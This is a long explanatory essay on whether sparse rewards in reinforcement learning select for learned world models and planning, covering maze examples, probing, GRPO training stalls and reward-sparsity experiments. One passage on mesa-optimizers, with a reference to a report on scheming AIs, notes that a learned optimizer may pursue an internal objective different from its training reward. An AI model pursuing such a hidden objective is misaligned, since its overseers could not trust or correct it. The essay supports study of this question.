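# Whether sparse rewards select for internal world models and planning

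## The claim and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward, without being shown the correct actions. A training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. Reward is called sparse when the score is zero on almost every step. For example, a board game may give a score only for a win, and a robot's task only for a finished assembly. Some writers on machine learning and AI safety suspect that a system that learns from sparse reward will have acquired a predictive model of its surroundings and the ability to plan with it, because simpler methods would never earn the reward. Others expect that a system trained on sparse reward will usually learn nothing.

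### A maze that pays only at the exit

For example, an agent (the system that acts) might have to find the exit of a maze of about fifty squares. On each step it tries to move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks it. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, called an episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose a move from what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, whose weights (its adjustable numbers) determine the probability of each move in each square. The return is the total reward over an episode, and designers often discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.95 per step, an agent that reaches the exit on its fourteenth move earns 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, while one that reaches it on its hundredth move earns about 0.006. A value function is a learned estimate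 of the expected return from a square or from a particular move in a square. An agent with good estimates for moves can walk straight to the exit by taking the highest-rated move in each square, without knowing where that move leads.

Training algorithms turn reward into changed behaviour in several ways. REINFORCE, one of the oldest, adjusts the policy directly. For every move a that the agent made in a square s, it changes the weights by

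η · G · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that move, the gradient ∇ points in the direction that would raise this probability, G is the return and η sets the size of the step. Moves from a successful episode become more probable. If the agent never reached the exit, G is zero, the change is zero, and the weights stay as they were.

Other algorithms adjust the value function. After each move, they shift the estimate for that move toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next square. When all the estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the final move onto the exit. A later visit can change the estimate for the move before it. In the simplest version, these updates spread backward through the maze one move at a time, and they can't start until the agent has found the exit by luck.

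### Three grades of world model

A world model, in the sense that matters for planning, is information in the agent that predicts how the environment changes in response to its actions. In the maze, it would include the fact that moving up from this square leads to that one. The term is also used more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people apply it to learned simulators, video generators and systems that jointly predict observations and actions, and that even a policy can be regarded as containing a model implicitly. Implicit models are the difficult case here because no designer built them in, so an investigator has to recover them. Claims to have recovered one come in three strengths.

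The weakest claim is that someone can recover the model from the agent's behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study goal-conditioned policies, which take the goal as an input. Their algorithm offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Each choice reveals which alternative is more likely to succeed, and from enough choices the algorithm estimates the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, without examining the inside of the network. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the best move for every combination of square and goal would pass the test, although an agent using it would only look up moves, without predicting their outcomes.

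Tables of that sort are one reason to look inside. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, imagine a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. They ask instead whether the model is present in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) what the network observes and f₁(α(w)) the activations that result. The network contains a model if some simple function g, typically a linear one, satisfies

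g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as the agent's position on a floor plan. Investigators call g a probe. Two checks keep the definition from being trivial. An equally simple function must not be able to read the same description off the raw observation, or the network has learned nothing by containing it; nor off the output, or the task has forced it to be there. So finding a map inside a maze agent means little if the agent's input was a picture of the map.

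Li and colleagues deliberately limit this definition to the current state of the world, leaving out the effects of actions. A planner needs to represent both, and a probe that locates the agent on a map tests only for the first.

The strongest claim is that the agent uses the model to choose what to do. Correlation can't establish this, because a network may carry information that its later layers don't use, so researchers have to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues describe a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracks whether the reviewer is pleased. When researchers held that neuron at zero during text generation, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. In the maze, researchers could edit the activations so that the internal map shows a wall across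 the left-hand corridor, then see whether the agent goes right. Even if it did, this wouldn't prove that the agent plans, because it might use its internal position only to retrieve a memorised move.

The three grades also do not form a strict hierarchy. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could have learned a good model and still act badly because of planning errors. A probe might then detect the model when their behavioural method does not.

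### Planning, and who does it

Planning can happen while the agent acts or while the algorithm trains it, and much confusion comes from treating these as one thing.

The first is decision-time planning, in which an agent predicts where its options lead before it acts. At a junction in a maze, for example, it predicts that the left corridor leads to a dead end and the right one to the exit, so it goes right. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, does this with a learned model and a search procedure that its designers wrote. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning for agents without such built-in parts. They set three conditions: the agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does.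 The definition allows any method of predicting consequences.

In background planning, the algorithm uses the model during training. Once the agent has found the maze's exit, the algorithm can simulate moves in a model of the maze and raise the estimated value of distant squares without taking more real steps. The trained policy may then react to each state without planning. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a current version for language-model agents. A world model predicts the states that would follow from the policy's candidate actions, a value function scores those states, and the scores train the policy. After training, the world model is discarded and the policy acts alone.

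An agent must therefore be distinguished from the algorithm that trained it, because the label for a training method does not establish what the trained agent does when it acts. "Model-free" describes a training method with no explicit world model, not the contents of the resulting network. Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained by a model-free method on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and reported finding plans in its activations that they could alter to steer it. The language agents just described are the reverse case, since they were trained with a world model but do not use it afterwards.

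*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, as a trained system that itself searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. An agent that had learned to plan would be an example. The definition concerns internal structure, so good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. A learned optimizer's objective may differ from the reward that trained it, which is why people concerned with AI safety want to know when such systems arise.

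### The argument in four premises

The argument from sparse reward to planning appears in the safety literature mostly in passing. dxu, in *dxu's shortform*, a series of forum posts, holds that inner optimizers arise in just those cases where simple heuristics about the path no longer suffice and the system has to work from the outcome it is after. Joe Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), finds it plausible that models trained on longer episodes will be more practised at reasoning about long-term consequences and will have better models of them. Carlsmith's subject is the length of episodes and not the rarity of reward, though the two often go together. A full version of the argument needs four premises:

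1. Contact. The learner meets the reward often enough to learn from it.
2. Necessity. Earning the reward requires predicting and comparing possible futures, because simpler policies fail.
3. Discovery. Training on the reward finds policies that predict and compare.
4. Source. The sparse reward does the selecting, and not an added training objective or a model inside the training algorithm.

Reward selects for planning if, among the policies training might have produced, it favours those that plan. The contact, necessity and discovery premises would together show that successful agents plan, but the source premise is also needed to show that they plan because of sparse reward.

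Contact is in tension with necessity. If random wandering soon finds a maze's exit, a simple policy can probably solve the maze, while an untrained network will probably almost never get through a maze that requires foresight. The argument therefore needs tasks between these extremes, or some help for the network to start learning.

The case for necessity starts from the lack of intermediate rewards. If the maze gave a small reward for each step that reduced the straight-line distance to the exit, a short-sighted policy would get some reward on most attempts. When the only reward is at the exit, a policy that gets most of the way there gets no more reward than one that stands still. The forum comment *long term planning is hard but maybe not super hard* argues that short-term feedback, by contrast, usually has some simpler solution than long-term planning, so gradient descent on that feedback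 does not typically produce a planner.

But removing the simple solutions that dense reward encourages does not remove all simple ones. If the maze is the same every time, an agent can get the full return by memorising a list of moves. That list is useless when each episode brings a new maze, and something like search then seems necessary. The reward is equally sparse in both cases, so the difference comes from the variety of mazes. An agent trained on the new mazes with generous hints would still have to find its way through them. dxu gives tic-tac-toe as the extreme case, where short-sighted rules play perfectly without search, but does not say where the crossover to outcome-based reasoning lies.

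*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out that classical results show world models are sufficient for optimal behaviour, but not that they are necessary. Its own theorems aim to show that, on certain structured families of prediction tasks, an agent must have predictive internal state if it has low average regret, meaning that its success falls little short of the best achievable. Having predictive state does not by itself amount to comparing possible futures. The theorems also assume a competent agent, so they do not establish whether training will produce one.

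The discovery premise concerns whether training can find a planning policy. Gradient training makes small changes, each of which has to improve performance or at least not reduce it. A planner needs a model, a way to propose plans and a way to judge them, and if one of these is missing, the other two may not increase reward. Sparse reward makes this worse because it gives no partial credit. Training might therefore never find a planning policy, even if that policy is the best possible one for the task.

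The source premise is the easiest to overlook, because systems that succeed on sparse reward often receive other help. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), for example, treats the success reward at the end of an episode as too sparse to rely on alone. Before training on task reward, it adds a stage that rewards a language model for predicting the next state of its environment. If the resulting agent has a good world model, the obvious explanation is that this stage trained it to have one. Sparse task reward was the reason for adding the stage. The same doubt arises wherever an algorithm adds an auxiliary predictive loss, which trains the network to predict observations or its own future representations, or an intrinsic reward for novelty or surprise.

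### The rival view

The rival view is that sparse reward can select for very little, because it mostly prevents learning. Suppose the way to the exit passes twenty forks, with two branches at each and no way back from a wrong one. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million episodes, and under REINFORCE the failures don't change its weights. After a thousand episodes of training, the weights would almost certainly be the same as at the start. Proponents of this view accept that some agents succeed on sparse reward and that some of these contain world models. They attribute the success to whatever got the agents to the reward: hints added to the reward, human demonstrations, earlier training, bonuses for exploring, or a model that the designers supplied.

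*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparison that fits this picture. Conventional reinforcement learning lost much of its performance when the hints were removed and only the sparse reward remained. Policies that a coding agent wrote from a readable model of the environment depended far less on dense reward. The world model was evidently useful when reward was sparse, but sparse reward had not produced it, and the conventional learners did not make up their loss by developing one.

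The best theoretical support is more qualified. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solve a small model in which an agent must finish close to a target to get most of its reward. They distinguish spatial sparsity, where few end positions are rewarded, from temporal sparsity, where reward comes late. Spatial sparsity can make learning time grow exponentially with the agent's initial error and with the number of spatial dimensions. Temporal sparsity does little harm. The agent learns to reach the target about as fast, then spends a further phase straightening its path. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) adds further distinctions.

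This fits poorly with the claim about planning, because delay is the part of sparsity that seems to call for foresight, and in this model delay does little harm to learning. The harm comes from the scarcity of rewarded end states, and it is much less obvious why that would favour a planner. Still, the model is a poor test of planning. The agent commits to all its movements at the start of the episode, nothing it does affects the target, and each time step has its own separate parameters. The agent cannot run into the kind of dead end that makes lookahead worthwhile in a maze. Vastola and Rajan also find that enough variation in the target's behaviour between episodes can make the slowdown polynomial instead of exponential.

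The two views disagree about a counterfactual, so success stories alone cannot settle the question. Settling it would require training the same network with the same algorithm on the same mazes, with hints in one group of runs and without them in the other, and then examining the agents that learned. If the agents trained without hints planned more, that would be some evidence that sparse reward selects for planning. On the rival view, very few agents would learn without hints, and those that did would look much like the agents trained with hints.

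## Kinds of sparse reward and how they stop learning

Sparse reward can select for planning only if the learner receives reward often enough to learn anything, which is the contact premise. Researchers use "sparse" for several properties of a task, and how often the learner receives reward depends on which of them the task has. Some barely slow learning, and others stop it completely.

### What can be sparse

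Sparse reward usually means low reward density. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) represents a task as a graph, in which each point is a situation and each arrow is a move from one situation to another. The density is the share of arrows that give more than the base reward, which is normally zero. In the paper's example, a small grid has 101 arrows, three of which lead to the goal, so the density is 3/101, or about 3%.

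Reward density, the share of possible moves that are rewarded, does not reliably indicate how difficult a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts blocked up to four of the unrewarded moves, one after another. Each block raised the density, since the three rewarded moves became a larger share of the total. But an agent moving at random reached the exit less often, presumably because it had lost useful routes.

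Delay, a separate property, is the number of steps between the behaviour that earned a reward and the reward itself. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of toy tasks in which an experimenter can set such properties one at a time. Besides delay, these include the length of the sequence an agent must complete before it gets any reward, the share of possible sequences that are rewarded, and the radius around a target within which the agent counts as having reached it. A small radius makes a task spatially sparse in Vastola and Rajan's sense.

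Delay and spatial sparsity can occur separately. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twenty times and receives no reward until the end. In one version of the task, the reward is the fraction of choices that were correct. In another, it is 1 if all twenty were correct and 0 otherwise. The delay is the same in both. In the first version, almost every sequence of choices leads to some reward, and each correct choice adds 1/20 to the return regardless of the others. A hundred random episodes are enough for the effect of any one choice to exceed twice its standard error. In the second version, only one of about a million sequences is rewarded. A panel of a million buttons, one of which gives an immediate reward, would be about as hard for a random agent, even though it involves no delay.

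Some tasks have subgoals that the agent must reach but that give no reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts define a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions between states whose removal would cut every route from start to goal. If none of these transitions is rewarded, the bottleneck has what they call zero-incentive dynamics. They study a grid game in which four agents must pass coloured lasers. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so the others can cross, but a beam of another colour kills it. The agents are rewarded for collecting gems and reaching an exit, but not for getting past a laser.

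HAVEN and MASER, two algorithms designed to discover subgoals, did no better on this game than VDN, an ordinary multi-agent algorithm that earlier work had shown to fail on it. Both completed the task once Molinghen and Lenaerts removed the zero-incentive dynamics. MASER chooses subgoals by their expected return, and before the team has ever succeeded, an unrewarded subgoal's expected return does not set it apart.

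In a smaller game, Molinghen and Lenaerts gave a reward the first time each agent crossed each laser, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. They then delayed this reward by up to four steps. Every version had the same reward density, but shorter delays produced better policies.

### Twenty correct choices in a row

In the version of the left-or-right task that rewards only a perfect record, an agent that makes each of n choices correctly with probability p succeeds with probability pⁿ. If it picks randomly between two options, its chance of getting twenty choices right is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, the same as in the maze with twenty forks. With ten choices the chance is one in 1,024, and with thirty it is less than one in a billion. After a million random episodes of the twenty-choice task, there is still a 39% chance that the agent has never succeeded.

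Although REINFORCE changes nothing until the first success, the true gradient, averaged over all possible episodes, is not exactly zero. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number θᵢ for each choice and makes that choice correctly with probability σ(θᵢ), where σ is the usual S-shaped function from numbers to probabilities. The expected return J is the product of the twenty probabilities, and its slope with respect to any θᵢ is

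J · (1 − σ(θᵢ)),

which at the start is half of 1/2²⁰, or about 0.0000005. So the reward landscape does slope in the right direction. But an agent that learns from samples never observes this gentle slope. It gets about a million updates of zero and then one large one.

With a step size of 1, the first success raises each probability from 0.50 to 0.62, and so increases the chance of a perfect record from one in a million to about one in 13,000. Further successes then come sooner and sooner, so nearly all of the training time passes before the first reward. The delay plays no part in this, because none of these figures would change if the agent sat idle for a thousand steps between its last choice and an undiscounted reward.

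A better starting policy does improve the odds. An agent that gets each choice right 70% of the time succeeds about once in 1,250 episodes, and at 90% it succeeds about once in eight. Partial feedback helps even more. If a checker reported after every choice whether the attempt was still correct, the agent would need about two tries per choice, or about 40 in total.

### The same stall in language models

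Developers often train language models by letting them attempt a problem and rewarding only a correct final answer. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the chance of sampling a correct solution here also falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning, since an early mistake can invalidate everything after it.

A widely used algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes G attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

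Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the algorithm sets every advantage to zero. The same happens if they all succeed. A model that solves a problem with probability p therefore produces a group without any signal with probability

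pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ,

as Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, points out. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1%, this comes to 92%. At a success rate of 10% it is 43%, and at 50% it is under 1%.

Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. On 51.4% of them, it failed every time or succeeded every time, which gives no training signal. To reduce this waste, Koyluoglu predicted which problems would give mixed results before generating any answers, and chose more of those. This removed between 55% and 96% of the groups of attempts without signal and increased the best accuracy gain from training from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points. But no method of choosing problems can produce a gradient on a problem with a success rate of zero.

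*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation across training checkpoints between performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed (r = −0.86). This fits the account, but it is weak evidence that these failures caused the poor performance, since a weaker model will fail on more problems anyway.

What usually rescues language models is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text before it meets any reward. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out how much this helps in a simplified model that picks N tokens in a row, each from k options, with one correct sequence per problem. Guessing uniformly succeeds with probability 1/kᴺ, which for k = 2 and N = 20 is the left-or-right task again. If the pretrained model already gives the correct answer with probability α, then bringing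 its failure rate down to ε takes a number of rewarded attempts that grows as

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ measures how clearly the correct token stands out from the others at each step. The length N has dropped out of the main term. A model that starts with one success in a thousand needs a number of attempts on the order of thousands, however long the answer is. But on problems where the pretrained model does little better than guessing, 1/α is itself exponential in N, and in the worst case no training algorithm that sees only final outcomes avoids this cost. A reward that checks each token does avoid it, and the number of checks then grows only in proportion to N.

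The theorem covers linear models with fixed features, so it is only a guide to real networks, but it suggests that outcome reward mostly strengthens behavior the model could already sometimes produce after pretraining. This is also a problem for the source premise, because a model that needed pretraining to find the reward may have gotten its foresight from pretraining too.

Experiments on problems that a model never solves have had mixed results. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a language model of 1.5 billion parameters a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a given tip. The model never succeeded on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried a plain variant of GRPO and three methods designed to encourage varied answers or give credit for intermediate steps, but the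 success rate stayed at zero with all four. All four worked on an easier graph with three branches of three nodes, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time.

Assigning credit to each reasoning step did not prevent failure. One of the methods judges a step by sampling several completions before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. When every completion fails, both estimates are zero, so the supposedly dense reward provides no more signal than the sparse one. Prakash and Buvanesh then had a stronger model write the completions for another of the methods, which produced a signal on about half of the steps or more. The trained model still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters.

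Changing the training data worked where these changes to the algorithm had not. When half of the training problems were graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned to solve the large graphs too, with plain training on final answers. Two other kinds of easy problem did not help, because the model learned to solve them but never the hard ones. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often stopped after trying two branches. When they had five branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list and showed no sign of backtracking. So the model learned something like search only when the problems easy enough for it to learn already required searching. The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, but it suggests that the reward has to come from the right kind of problem.

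Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used a temporary dense reward to help a model learn from a sparse one. The model had to write programs in an invented language for sorting robots, and at the start it solved none of the problems even in 128 attempts. Rewarding only fully correct programs produced no learning. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no fully correct programs. Sun and colleagues therefore used this partial credit as a warm-up, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, the model wrote a fully correct program less than 1% of the time. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

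The long plateau probably included some successes to learn from. Each training step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in a thousand would have given at least one success on about every other step. The dense reward had made it possible for the sparse reward to do the final selection.

Hints can serve the same purpose. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model first makes K unguided attempts and, if needed, revises its answer Kg times with guidance. With success rates p and s for the two kinds of attempt, it finds at least one success with probability

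1 − (1 − p)ᴷ (1 − s)ᴷᵍ.

For four attempts of each kind, p = 1% and s = 30%, this is about 77%, compared with 8% for eight unguided attempts. In a simulation that mixed easy and hard problems, unguided GRPO learned the easy ones and made no progress on the hard ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a little help from a teacher on selected problems just beyond its reach, until groups of attempts contain some successes. This improved the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary training did.

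### Distance, dimension and delay

In the cases so far, learning stalls because too few episodes end in reward, not because the reward is delayed. Vastola and Rajan's pursuit model, in which delay did little harm, expresses this difference as a formula.

An agent moves through a space of D dimensions in M time steps. It picks a velocity uₜ for each step, with some random noise for exploration, and the movements add up to an endpoint x. The return is

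−(α/2) Σ ‖uₜ‖² Δt + g (κ/2π)^(D/2) exp(−κ‖x − f‖²/2).

The first term is a small penalty for effort. The second is a bump of reward around the target f, with its height set by g and κ. A larger κ makes the bump narrower, and the agent has to finish within about 1/√κ of the target to get much reward. The training algorithm is REINFORCE, with a small learning rate and so many episodes that random variation averages out in the equations.

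The agent's average endpoint then moves toward the target at a speed that depends on what Vastola and Rajan call the hitting probability. If exploration is equally strong in all directions, this is

p_hit = (β/2π)^(D/2) exp(−βd²/2),

where d is the distance from the average endpoint to the target. The quantity 1/β, the effective size of the target, is 1/κ plus the variance of the exploration noise. Noise enlarges the target because an agent that aims at the wrong place sometimes lands in the right one.

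Close to the target, learning is fast. Far away, the exponential factor makes p_hit tiny, and the agent improves so slowly that it stays far away. Starting from a distance d₀ of more than a few target widths, the time to learn is approximately

t ≈ 1/(ηgβ²) · (2π/β)^(D/2) · exp(βd₀²/2) / d₀²,

with η the learning rate. If the starting distance grows from four target widths to six, learning takes nearly ten thousand times as long. Extra dimensions have a similar effect, because the agent can be wrong in each of them and the squared errors add up. With a typical error of one target width per dimension, each added dimension multiplies the learning time by about four.

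The number of time steps M does not appear in the formula. The reward depends only on the sum of the movements, so dividing the journey into more steps does not make the target smaller or further away. Even in the later phase, when the effort term straightens the path, the remaining error shrinks exponentially.

This benign result comes partly from the model's assumptions. A reward at the end of an episode credits good and bad actions alike, which makes updates noisy, and more steps usually mean more noise. The model removes this noise by averaging over episodes. It also scales the learning rate with the number of steps. Without that scaling, learning time would grow in proportion to M, though still not exponentially. The agents that Molinghen and Lenaerts found were hurt by delays of up to four steps were in ordinary training, with noise and with several agents learning at once.

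A more important assumption for planning is that a later movement can offset a poor early one. In the left-or-right task, nothing offsets a wrong choice, and each additional step adds another condition that the ending has to meet. The learning time therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps, as it does with the number of dimensions. Delay is harmful when a longer episode also shrinks the share of endings that earn a reward, which it usually does in a maze with dead ends.

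Vastola and Rajan describe two ways to reduce the slowdown. The first is to adjust the exploration noise during training so that it always reaches about as far as the target. Learning time then grows with the cube of the starting distance, but it is still exponential in the number of dimensions. The second is to point the noise along the line from the agent's current endpoint to the target. This is the best direction, but an agent that has never found the target doesn't know it.

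The second way needs no such knowledge. Suppose the target's position varies between episodes and the agent observes features that predict it. While the agent's weights for these features are wrong, it misses by a different amount each time and occasionally hits. Training first pushes the weights further from their correct values, which scatters the endpoints more widely and produces more hits. The extra hits improve the average aim, and the weights then return toward their correct values. This is how variation keeps the slowdown polynomial. Variety between episodes makes a memorised list of moves useless in a maze, but it can also help an agent find the reward. This result is the best theoretical support for the idea that contact and necessity might occur together, though it comes from a linear policy that cannot react to anything during an episode.

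### What the reward teaches

Frequent reward can also fail. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen trained agents on a grid called MysteryPath, where an invisible path leads to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back, but the path stays the same throughout the episode, which lasts at most 128 steps. The agent therefore has to discover the path by stepping off it and remember what it learns.

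They used six network architectures, five with some form of memory and one without, and trained each with no exploration bonus and with two different ones, E3B and NovelD, which pay for new observations. They then varied the task reward in four ways:

- Sparse: 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else.
- Penalty: the same, minus 1/128 for every step off the path.
- Aligned: an added 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.
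- Distractor: tiny payments for re-entering squares the agent has already visited.

The table gives the share of evaluation episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over ten runs. Each cell lists the results without a bonus, with E3B, and with NovelD.

| Architecture | Sparse | Penalty | Aligned | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | .14 / .18 / .18 | .00 / .17 / .13 | .31 / .18 / .26 | .03 / .18 / .18 |
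| LSTM | .14 / .17 / .19 | .00 / .17 / .13 | .26 / .18 / .26 | .06 / .18 / .19 |
| RetNet | .16 / .56 / .53 | .00 / .55 / .57 | .75 / .61 / .78 | .07 / .55 / .53 |
| GatedDeltaNet | .17 / .63 / .59 | .00 / .58 / .59 | .67 / .65 / .82 | .02 / .62 / .57 |
| Mamba-2 | .20 / .34 / .30 | .00 / .31 / .25 | .44 / .31 / .44 | .02 / .34 / .29 |
| No memory | .06 / .00 / .04 | .00 / .00 / .01 | .05 / .01 / .05 | .01 / .00 / .04 |

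The most striking result is in the penalty column, where every architecture ended at zero without a bonus. An agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty, so the best policy is the same as with the sparse reward. But the agents stayed on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out. Until an agent reaches the goal, the penalty is its only information about the task, and it discourages the steps that would reveal the path. Both bonuses overcame this problem, even though NovelD's was only 0.3 times as large per step as the penalty.

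A reward's usefulness does not come from its frequency. The rewards in the aligned and distractor columns arrive about equally often, but rewarding progress along the path raised RetNet from .16 to .75, while rewarding revisits to squares lowered it to .07.

Memory mattered as much as exploration. The same bonus raised GatedDeltaNet from .17 to .63 but raised the GRU, an older type of recurrent network, only from .14 to .18. The older networks caught up on another task, where the agent had to remember one object and turn the correct way at a junction. The GRU and the LSTM were at chance there without a bonus and rose to .92 and .98 with E3B. The bonuses did almost nothing on a third task, which required repeating ten symbols in reverse order. On that task, the GRU scored .91 when it was rewarded symbol by symbol and .90 when it received the same total reward at the end. Timing alone made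 hardly any difference, as in the pursuit model.

Malegaonkar and colleagues explain these patterns with two further definitions of sparsity. Both use a reward machine, a finite automaton that updates its state from the agent's observations and actions and outputs reward. A reward is structurally sparse if some reward machine reproduces the expected return while storing less of the past than is needed to predict the next observation and reward, or if no machine can reproduce the return. In MysteryPath, a single-state machine that outputs 1 at the goal is enough to reproduce the return. It stores nothing about the path, so the reward never directly trains the agent to remember it. In the symbol task, by contrast, any machine that outputs the correct reward must store the whole sequence.

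Potential sparsity concerns the ranking of actions. A reward is potentially sparse if a policy that always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward would do better with an added bonus for moving to more promising situations. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that if a reward is sparse in neither sense, this policy is optimal without the bonus, so lookahead cannot improve it.

This supports the intuition behind the necessity premise, but only in one direction. When a reward is potentially sparse, the present choice has to draw on information about the future, but a learned value function can supply that information without a world model. The theorem also describes the best policy, not whether training will find it. A successful agent in MysteryPath might well have learned a map, since the task requires a memory of the layout that the reward never directly trains, but the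 experiments measured only behaviour.

### Sparse rewards that work

Some sparse rewards are easy to reach and produce better behaviour than dense ones. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to touch a target. One reward penalised the arm for its distance from the target. Another, the minimum-time reward, was −1 on every step until the arm reached the target and nearly stopped. Because this reward never varies, only the length of an episode shows how well the arm did.

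Agents with the guiding reward learned faster, but those with the minimum-time reward performed better in the end, reaching the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, they also scored higher on the guiding reward itself. The minimum-time reward has no distance term that could mislead an agent, but sparsity was not the only difference between the groups, because the minimum-time episodes also ended differently and required the arm to stop. A third group, which earned 1 for every step inside the target and 0 elsewhere, did not perform as well as the minimum-time agents.

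Unlike the penalty on MysteryPath, a penalty on every step did not make these agents stop moving. Standing still incurred the same penalty as moving, so they could not avoid it by waiting.

Vasan and colleagues also found that they could predict success from how often the untrained policy reached the goal by accident. About ten hits in 20,000 steps were enough. At that rate, with their settings, roughly one in eight of the small batches of stored experience the agent learned from would contain an arrival at the goal. The number of hits depended on the time limit after which the arm restarted from a new position, so they chose limits that produced enough hits. Four real robots then learned tasks from camera images within two to three hours. Counting accidental hits turns the contact premise into a practical test, which tasks pass only if random movement already succeeds now and then. Touching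 a target may not require much foresight, so the robots' success is little evidence that sparse reward produces planners.

*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward during training. The agent was first rewarded only at the goal, and later also for approaching it, in a way that did not change which policy was best. On a robot-arm task, this schedule scored 94.15 at its best, compared with 64.23 for dense reward throughout. Sparse reward throughout scored 0.00, as did every schedule that began dense and turned sparse. The sparse-first schedule also did best in several simulated mazes.

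These results suggest that the early sparse phase helped, but on the arm task the agent probably didn't learn from reward during it. An agent that scores zero after a full course of sparse training is unlikely to have earned much reward in the first quarter. Park and colleagues argue that free exploration gives the network better starting weights, and the varied experience stored during that phase may also help. The benefit also depended on when the switch came. Of three switching points on the arm task, only the latest clearly beat dense reward, and the other two scored about 65.

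The dense-first schedules failed, but Sun and colleagues found that their language model needed a dense phase before the sparse reward could work. The results probably differ because of what each policy could do when the reward switched. By then, the language model occasionally produced a fully correct program among hundreds of attempts per step. The arm had dense reward for at most a quarter of its training, and if it still could not reach the target by then, the sparse reward had no successes to reinforce.

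## Does earning a sparse reward require a world model?

The necessity premise holds that an agent that has met a sparse reward often enough to learn from it can collect it every time only by predicting and comparing possible futures. This premise is easier to test in theory than the others because it concerns which policies would earn the reward, whether or not training would find them. A combination lock is a good test case because its reward is very sparse and small changes to the lock change what an agent must know to open it.

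### A lock with a fixed code

The code has five digits and never changes. On each step the agent presses one digit and sees how many correct digits it has entered in a row. A wrong digit takes it back to the start, and the fifth correct digit opens the lock and gives the only reward, which is 1. An agent that presses digits at random needs about 111,000 presses on average, compared with five for an agent that has memorised the code.

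The memorised code is the best possible policy, and using it involves no prediction. The agent would press the same five digits whether a wrong digit jammed the lock, set off an alarm or did nothing. Since the same code is optimal for all of these locks, it can't contain the information that distinguishes them. A planner would need some of that information to compare the right digit with the alternatives.

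*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in general terms. A model of the environment predicts what would follow from any series of actions, while a model of the joint system predicts only what happens when a particular agent acts as it usually does. For the agent with the memorised code, the joint model is a loop of five presses.

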